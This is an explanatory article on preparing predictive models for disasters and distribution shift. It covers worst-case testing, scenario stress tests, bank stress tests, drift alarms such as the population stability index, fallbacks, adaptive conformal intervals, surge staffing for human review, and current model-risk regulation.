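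On real data, the average loss for each kind of case is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate it with a second model and correct for part of the estimation error. They tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The models performed similarly, but the loss in the worst 5% of the data was up to six times the average.

They also compared four models that classify satellite images, using images from before 2014. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on the image model CLIP, did best on the worst subgroups. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time, while the model with the lowest average loss was right 51%. In Africa, where all four models did worst, the figures were 38% and 31%. This supports using worst-case results to choose a model, although it is only one comparison of four models.

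### Are worst-case results too pessimistic to use?

A disaster is unlikely to affect only the cases a model handles worst. In the ten-case example, a disaster that doubled the number of cases with a loss of 3 would slightly lower the average loss, but the worst-case figure for α = 20% would stay at 9. A manager who treated 9 as a forecast would probably buy too many safeguards. Li and colleagues accept that training models for the worst case often makes them too conservative.

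The results are more useful for comparing models and finding groups on which a model performs poorly. If the worst fifth of a sepsis model's cases are mostly patients in intensive care, the hospital can have doctors check those patients without changing anything elsewhere. Testers can also base α on the size of a real group instead of choosing an arbitrary number. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

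The cost of a safeguard also has to be weighed against how often it will be needed. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a formula for data that alternate between calm and crisis:

extra loss = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis loss − calm loss)

If a model's error rate is 4% in calm periods and 20% in crises, and crises rise from 1% of cases to 5%, its average error rate rises by 0.04 × 16, or 0.64 percentage points. A stress test can estimate the 20% error rate, but when a model is deployed, nobody knows what share of its future cases will come from crises.

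### The case for scenario-based forecast tests

Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers test forecasting models in the wrong way. Benchmarks usually report the average forecast error on past data. Robustness tests typically add random noise, delete random values or make tiny changes to the input that are designed to mislead the model. In a real crisis, errors in the input begin at a particular time, last for a period, affect related inputs together and can spread from a faulty sensor to a bad decision.

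The paper, from October 2026, proposes that each test record contain five things:

- the altered inputs
- the outcomes to predict
- the scenario's settings, such as how long a power cut lasts
- the rule that turns ordinary data into crisis data
- a difficulty level that rises with the settings.

Researchers would then report the error for each setting instead of one overall average. They would also vary real-world changes and data faults separately, much as Leest and colleagues do.

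The design sorts failures by how long they last and how many data series they involve. The examples here apply it to meal delivery.

| | One series | Several series |
|---|---|---|
| Short event | Orders surge during a football final | Rain and orders each look normal, but orders no longer rise when it rains |
| Lasting change | Office lunches disappear for months, and some records go missing | A faulty order feed leads to bad forecasts, then to too few couriers |

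The categories do not fit every disaster neatly. A blackout is short, but it can set off the kind of chain reaction that the paper classifies as a lasting change.

Pretrained models may have seen a benchmark's data during training, and altering the records only partly solves this problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that a newly altered record cannot have been in the training data. But if testers alter the inputs and leave the outcomes unchanged, a model that has memorised the outcomes could still score well.

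Some critics would rather test models on real crises than artificial ones. According to the paper, real crises are too rare to cover the range of possible failures, and an artificial scenario is realistic if it preserves the way the parts affect each other. This argument is reasonable for a sensor fault, which engineers understand well, but less convincing for people's behaviour in a new kind of emergency, because the testers' assumptions determine the outcomes.

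The main text reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether models that pass such tests do better in real crises. The San Diego results suggest that a scenario that looks more severe does not always produce a larger error, so researchers would need to check the difficulty level against how models perform.

### What bank stress tests add

Bank regulators have tested banks against hypothetical scenarios for years. The US stress test dates from the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed to Release Wall Street Bank Stress Test Results on June 24* (2026). It estimates whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession, and regulators normally use the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses (Federal Reserve, 2026).

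In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10% and economic output fell by 4.6%. The Federal Reserve reported in June that the 32 banks would have lost more than $708 billion, but that their combined capital ratio would have fallen by only 1.6 percentage points and stayed above the minimum. The results did not change capital requirements that year.

Machine learning teams could borrow the idea of a pass mark tied to a decision from bank stress tests. A bank passes if it has enough capital left, however large its losses. Similarly, a hospital testing an alert model could require that nurses be able to check every alert within 15 minutes, instead of setting a minimum accuracy.

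A bank stress test differs from a test of a machine learning model mainly in that it uses models to examine the bank. The Federal Reserve projects losses by running each bank's data and the scenario through its own models. If the relation between unemployment and defaults changes, as it did in 2020, those projections could be wrong too. A machine learning stress test therefore has to vary that relation as well as the economic inputs.

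Before the 2008 crisis, the US regulator of the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tied their capital requirements to a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, call the test a spectacular failure. It failed partly because the regulator left the mortgage model unchanged while the rule was in force, and partly because the house-price scenario was not severe enough.

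### Do scenarios only repeat the last crisis?

A bank test designed after 2008 centres on recessions and falling property prices. The pandemic brought higher unemployment than the 2026 test scenario but fewer defaults, so a team that copied the 2008 crisis would have prepared for the wrong outcome.

Zhao and colleagues propose that testers combine familiar parts of crises in new ways, such as a surge in demand with a loss of sensors. This produces new crises, but only from parts someone has already thought of. Testers can reduce this problem by starting from the list of what each input depends on. A test in which a third of a city's traffic signals go dark applies equally to a substation fire, a storm and an earthquake, so testers do not have to predict which one will happen.

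Preparing a model for a past crisis can also help it handle a different one, as it did when Doumèche and colleagues tuned an electricity model on lockdown data and tested it on the 2022 energy crisis. Both events reduced demand, so testers should also try each past change in reverse, such as a rise in demand instead of a fall, which takes little extra work.

### A blackout and a delivery-demand forecast

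A fictional meal delivery company forecasts orders for each half of a city and sends couriers where it expects orders. On a normal evening, restaurants in the east receive 500 orders an hour and those in the west receive 700. Each courier delivers two orders an hour. The forecast for each half is the average of its orders in the latest hour and its orders at the same time last week.

The testers choose a power cut that hits the east at 5 pm, and trace its effect on each input:

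| Input | Depends on | Effect of the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the latest hour | Mobile network, restaurants' tablets | Changes with demand, or freezes if the feed fails |
| Orders last week | Stored records | None |
| Time and day | Clock | None |

Most restaurants in the east cannot cook, so orders there fall to 100 an hour. Customers turn to restaurants in the west, where the testers assume orders rise by 40% to 980 an hour. The testers run the forecast for 6 to 7 pm with and without the blackout, and with and without a frozen order feed.

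| Run | Forecast, east / west | Actual orders, east / west | Error in total | Late orders in the west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 500 / 700 | 500 / 700 | 0% | 0 |
| Frozen feed only | 500 / 700 | 500 / 700 | 0% | 0 |
| Blackout only | 300 / 840 | 100 / 980 | 6% | 140 |
| Blackout and frozen feed | 500 / 700 | 100 / 980 | 11% | 280 |

The frozen feed does no harm on a normal evening but doubles the number of late orders in a blackout. A test of the feed alone would not have shown this. The last row also applies to the first hour of the blackout even if the feed works, because the 5 pm forecast uses orders from before the power failed.

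The forecast's total error looks acceptable in the third row, but 100 couriers are idle in the east while the west is 70 short. A dispatcher could fix the shortage by moving 70 couriers from east to west. That safeguard needs its own test, because the blackout might also cut the mobile network the dispatcher uses to reach them.

If traffic signals lost power, each courier could slow to 1.5 orders an hour. With a working feed, the 420 couriers in the west would then deliver 630 orders and leave 350 late. A perfect forecast would have put 490 couriers there, but 245 orders would still have been late. Most of the delay would therefore come from the assumption that each courier delivers two orders an hour, which a better forecast would not correct.

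The 40% rise in the west is a guess, so the testers also look for how large a rise would make the result unacceptable. If the company can tolerate 100 late orders an hour and couriers keep their normal speed, it can handle a rise of up to 29% with a working feed, or 14% with a frozen one. A company that was delivering in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 could compare these limits with its own orders from that evening.

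## Preparing monitoring, fallbacks and people

The delivery company's stress test showed that, with a working order feed, the company can cope with a rise of up to 29% in the west's orders. During a real blackout, somebody still has to notice when orders pass that limit, choose a response and find the people to carry it out.

### Alarms on inputs, outputs and outcomes

Engineers can monitor a deployed model with three kinds of alarm. An input alarm compares incoming data with the training data. An output alarm tracks the model's predictions, for example by counting alerts per day. An outcome alarm compares the predictions with what actually happened.

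| Alarm | Example | When it can sound | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of cancer appointments with no recent tests | At once | Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Outputs | Share of hospital patients with a sepsis alert | At once | Changes that cancel out in the total |
| Outcomes | Gap between predicted and actual electricity demand | After the label delay | Everything since the latest known outcome |

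Alarms on a model's output take little extra work, because the organisation already has the predictions. In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 15% by two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. An alarm set at 15% could have sounded a week or two before Michigan paused its alerts. The alarm also needs a lower limit, because a model can fail by flagging too few patients, as the Pennsylvania cancer model did.

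### The population stability index

Banks need early warnings more than most, because they wait so long for defaults. The measure they use most is the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The bank sorts customers into bins, for example by income, and compares the share in each bin with the share when it built the model:

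PSI = sum over all bins of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Here q is the old share, P is the new share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose each of four bins held 25% of customers, and the shares are now 10, 20, 30 and 40%.

| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

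By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. A PSI of 0.23 therefore counts as a small change, even though the first bin has lost 60% of its share.

These thresholds have a weak statistical basis because they ignore the number of customers and bins. With 100 customers in ten equal bins, random variation alone pushes the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. With 10,000 customers, it would rarely push the index above even 0.002. The index also becomes infinite if a bin was empty before and is not now, which could easily happen in a disaster, for example if a lender adds a new repayment status such as "payment paused".

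An ordinary significance test has the opposite fault. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. They suggest two measures that don't depend on sample size. One is the overlap between the old and new shares, which is 80% in the four-bin example. The other averages the change in each bin relative to its normal spread. It also comes to 0.23 in that example, but its recommended threshold is 0.1, so by this measure the same customers have changed enough to matter in practice.

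The two results conflict because each threshold is a rule of thumb. A bank could instead set a stricter limit for models that put more money at risk, which is the principle behind a third measure in the paper. Even then, crossing the limit would be a reason to investigate but would not prove damage, since Bishi et al. and Lee both found that larger shifts did not reliably cause more harm.

Wide bins can also hide a change. If everyone in a £20,000 to £30,000 income bin drops from £29,000 to £21,000, the PSI stays at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise banks to check the raw data too.

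### Why input alarms miss concept shift and outcome alarms come late

If the four bins keep their 25% shares but customers in every bin become twice as likely to default, the PSI is still zero, because the formula doesn't include outcomes. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of this problem in models that predict whether people will repay overdue debts. Such a model can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make its customers less able to pay.

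Input alarms can also go off without good reason. If a new lender checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign, each person gains an extra credit enquiry, and a model that counts enquiries will score them all as riskier. The index responds to this in the same way as to a real change in customers.

Outcome alarms measure what the organisation cares about, but only after a delay. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%, it needs 12 months to learn whether about five of them default. The result may still be unclear, because even if the model's risk estimates are correct, eight or more customers will default about one time in eight.

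Staff can sometimes shorten the wait by checking a random sample by hand. In the earlier sepsis example, a surge of 78 alerts a day had two possible explanations, one in which 8% of the alerts were true and one in which 38% were. A doctor who reviewed 50 alerts would find about 4 true ones in the first case and 19 in the second. At ten minutes a record, the review would take roughly one working day. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 8% from the pre-pandemic 11%, but that difference would hardly affect what the hospital should do.

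The frequency of checks matters as much as their type. Slides from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, suggest that checking every six months may be too rare for models that update themselves (PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025)). They also warn that common tools for explaining which inputs drive a model's predictions assume the inputs are unrelated, and can rank them wrongly when they are related. A team that uses one of these tools to trace an alarm to its cause may pick the wrong input, particularly in a disaster that moves many inputs together.

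### Choosing a response

An alarm leaves the team with six choices.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Harm is slow or small, and the alarm may be false | Any errors continue |
| Widen its uncertainty | Users can plan for a range, for example with reserve power | The forecast itself stays wrong |
| Adjust the threshold | The model still ranks cases correctly | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
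| Retrain | Outcomes arrive quickly | It needs data from after the shift |
| Switch to a fallback | Harm is fast and a simpler method still works | The fallback is usually less accurate in ordinary times |
| Stop | Wrong outputs are worse than none | Correct outputs are lost too |

The outcomes that grocery and electricity models predict are known within about a day, so engineers can adjust a threshold or correct forecasts by hand for a few days and then retrain. A lender can't retrain until defaults have happened, but in the meantime it can keep using the model to rank applicants and make smaller loans, or add a margin to the predicted default rate. Both options have drawbacks. In 2020, for example, an extra margin would have raised default forecasts that were already too high.

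If harm comes within minutes, as with robotaxis, there may be no time to find the cause before acting. A team can decide whether to switch to a fallback by roughly comparing costs. Suppose a fallback costs £1,000 an hour more than a working model, and a broken model costs £20,000 an hour more than a working one. Switching saves money on average if the chance that the model is broken exceeds 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. A team that waited until it was 90% sure would lose far more than one that accepted some false alarms. If a broken model cost only £1,500 an hour more, it would be better to wait for stronger evidence, until the chance reached about 67%.

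The PRA's slides recommend that banks consider approving fallback models in advance because a machine learning model may get worse so abruptly that there is little time to fix it. They suggest kill switches as a last resort. Approving these measures in advance also means naming someone who may use the switch at any hour. Michigan's committee had the authority to pause sepsis alerts but took three to four weeks to do so.

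A fallback should not depend on the inputs that have failed. The decision trees that many lenders adopted in 2020 still used credit scores inflated by pandemic relief. An electricity forecast that repeats demand from the most recent similar day needs no weather data and picks up new behaviour within a day or so, though it doesn't help on the first day. Running the fallback every day alongside the main model, without acting on its output, shows how large the fallback's errors normally are and reveals faults before it is needed.

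Stopping a system takes as much planning as switching to a fallback. A hospital can silence an alert and leave the patient's care to doctors, but a robotaxi operator has to plan where its cars will stop.

### Prediction intervals that adapt

Widening a model's uncertainty means replacing a single figure with a range. Conformal prediction sets that range from the model's past errors. If 90% of a model's past demand forecasts were within 1 GW of the truth, the range is the new forecast plus or minus 1 GW. It will contain actual demand about 90% of the time as long as new errors resemble past ones, but a disaster breaks that assumption.

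Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after every outcome. They let α be the share of past errors that the interval leaves out. For a target of 90%, α starts at 0.1 and changes like this:

new α = α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.02, a miss lowers α by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.2, which narrows it. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, so coverage settles at 90%.

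In this invented example, past errors followed a bell curve, and a lockdown then makes every forecast 1.3 GW too high.

| Day | Errors left out (α) | Interval | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | ± 1.00 GW | Outside |
| 2 | 8.2% | ± 1.06 GW | Outside |
| 3 | 6.4% | ± 1.13 GW | Outside |
| 4 | 4.6% | ± 1.21 GW | Outside |
| 5 | 2.8% | ± 1.34 GW | Inside |

The interval now covers actual demand, but its centre is still 1.3 GW too high. Someone who uses only the middle figure gains nothing.

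Gibbs and Candès prove that over a long period the share of misses approaches 10% whatever the data do. The reason is that α can never stray more than γ below 0 or above 1. It would keep falling if misses stayed too common, and keep rising if they stayed too rare. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most:

(0.9 + γ) / (γ × T)

With γ at 0.02, that is 46 percentage points after 100 predictions and 4.6 points after 1,000. The method could therefore miss more than half the time over the first hundred predictions of a crisis and still meet the guarantee. A thousand predictions take about three weeks for a model that forecasts every half-hour, and nearly three years for one that forecasts once a day.

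A useless interval can also meet the guarantee. Suppose every new error is larger than any past error, and engineers never add them to the old ones. After six misses, α drops below zero and the interval becomes unlimited, so it includes any possible demand. The method then repeats a cycle of one miss followed by nine unlimited intervals, which gives exactly 90% coverage. Adding recent errors to the old ones prevents this. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes an older algorithm, EnbPI, that recalibrates on a fixed window of recent data.

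Coverage can also be uneven. An overall figure of 90% could mean 95% in nine regions and 45% in a tenth region that has just flooded.

The method can work well in practice with enough data. *Green SARC* (2026) studied a system that limits the cost of running AI agents, calibrating its intervals on short conversations and then using them on long ones. Fixed intervals were too wide, covering 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so the system would reject work that fit within its cost limit. Adaptive intervals brought coverage back to 90.0%. The change from short to long conversations was a milder test than a disaster would be.

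γ is hard to choose because a high value reacts quickly but makes the intervals fluctuate in calm periods. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes a method that adapts to shifts of different sizes, which need not be known beforehand. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes revising earlier predictions as new data arrive. In a simulation with an abrupt shift, this approach had 90.5% coverage with an average interval width of 2.9, while four other models using the standard adaptive update had widths of 3.9 to 6.3.

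All these methods learn from outcomes, so label delay limits them as much as it limits retraining. They suit electricity and grocery models, where outcomes are known quickly, but a lender would wait a year or more for the first correction.

### Staffing human review for a surge

If people check a model's decisions, the organisation should have enough reviewers for the worst day it plans for. The number required depends on how many cases there are, how long each one takes and what share of staff can work. This example also keeps reviewers busy only 80% of the time, so that they can absorb short peaks.

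| | Average day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 120 | 240 |
| Minutes per case | 5 | 6 |
| Hours of work arriving per hour | 10 | 24 |
| Reviewers needed at work | 13 | 30 |
| Share of staff absent | None | A quarter |
| Reviewers needed on the payroll | 13 | 40 |

The number of cases doubles, but the number of staff needed triples because unfamiliar cases take longer and some reviewers are ill or cannot travel. An organisation with only 13 reviewers would have about ten at work, who could check at most 100 of the 240 cases each hour.

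Few companies will keep 27 extra reviewers on the payroll in case of a disaster, but they can reduce the number of cases that need review. Waymo did this by giving all the cars in a blacked-out region a single answer about dark traffic signals. If similar measures cut the 240 cases to 100, the company would need 17 reviewers on its payroll, four more than usual. It could train four people from other teams and have them practise a few times a year.

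The company also has to decide in advance which cases go unchecked. People should review irreversible decisions first, while video removals can wait because a wrongly removed video can go back online later. Before a crisis, reserve staff need equipment, access rights and, as YouTube's experience in 2020 shows, legal clearance to work from home.

Some regulators doubt that human review is much of a safeguard. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest it is more important to keep overall accountability for AI. A surge in cases adds to the doubt, because a reviewer with a growing queue is tempted to approve whatever the model proposes. Tracking how often reviewers overrule the model and how long they spend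 on each case would help show whether they are still checking.

### Rehearsing without staff, power or data

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one while an organiser reveals it in stages. The scenario can come from a stress test. For a hospital that uses sepsis alerts, it could run like this:

| Time | What the organiser removes | What the team has to work out |
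|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | A third of the nurses, while alerts double | Which alerts can wait, and who decides |
| 11 a.m. | Blood results, which now arrive six hours late | Whether the score treats them as missing or as normal |
| 2 p.m. | Power to the ward's computers | How to find patients with sepsis using paper records |
| 4 p.m. | The doctor who can pause the alerts | Who is next in line, and how to reach them |

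An observer times each decision and notes every phone number that doesn't work. Staff absences matter because plans tend to rely on the person who wrote them being there. At Crosby, the manager who had met the insurer's engineers retired months before the flood.

A discussion cannot show whether the switch works, so the hospital should also turn the alerts off for an hour on a quiet day, use the fallback, and then turn the alerts back on. The exercise should also include outsiders who would depend on the system. San Francisco's dispatchers failed to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline in June 2025, and a joint rehearsal that autumn might have exposed the same problem before the December blackout.

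### Returning to normal

The rule for ending emergency measures should be stricter than the one for starting them. Suppose a hospital pauses its alerts when the model flags 15% of patients, and resumes them when the share falls below 15%. If the share hovers around that level, the alerts will go on and off every few days. Requiring a share below 11% for two weeks would avoid this, but the pause would be longer.

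Before the model resumes, staff can run it without acting on its predictions and compare those predictions with outcomes. But a short trial can miss rare serious mistakes. If the model makes none in n cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For example, if a robotaxi company's remote staff overruled none of 300 decisions at dark signals, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, there would be 70 errors in the 7,000 crossings that Waymo's cars made during the blackout.

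Temporary corrections also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. The PRA (2023) expects banks to set criteria for reducing and removing manual adjustments, and to report a model's results with and without them. If a bank keeps needing the same adjustment, it should consider whether the model is badly designed.

Engineers then have to decide whether to train on the crisis data. The effect of doing so has varied. DoorDash forecast better with a year of data that included the first surge, but lockdown data later made some electricity forecasts worse, and including pandemic loans did little to improve Breeden's credit scores. The safest course is to refit the model with and without the crisis data and compare both versions on the newest outcomes. The PRA lists a similar comparison among its monitoring tests.

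Disaster data that harm the everyday model are still worth keeping, because they make the most realistic stress test for the next model. The records should show which decisions the fallback made. Otherwise, a later model may learn from applicants the fallback refused, or patients it never flagged, as if the old model had judged them.

### What regulators require in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. In the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators tell banks to monitor whether models still perform as markets and customers change, and to have procedures for responding to problems. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validating it if the bank adds controls, such as limits on the model's use. Regulators also ask banks to consider risks that several models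 share because they rely on the same data or assumptions, as many models did in the pandemic.

Banks do not have to follow this guidance. Regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including those two kinds, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

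The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank's fallback could be one of these, so the method it uses in a crisis might get less scrutiny than the model it replaces.

British expectations are more specific. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It covers every model that informs their business decisions, including those from outside suppliers. Banks should set thresholds for acceptable performance and decide in advance what to do when a model crosses them, such as restricting its use or switching to an alternative. They should also test models in plausible scenarios to find the conditions in which performance stays acceptable. Those conditions are close to the stated limits that structural engineers work with, which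 predictive models usually lack.

Since April 2026, the PRA has expected these banks to use SS1/23, rather than a separate statement, to assess how they manage their stress-test models. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) explains that this removes a duplicate requirement. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how UK financial firms treat customers, added examples of good and poor practice in October (*AI in financial services*, 2026).

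The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on this subject do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their operating environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The wording would cover many effects of an unrelated disaster, but it sets no numerical standard for resilience.

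*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model it deployed before December 2027 without meeting the robustness duties, as long as it did not significantly change the model's design.
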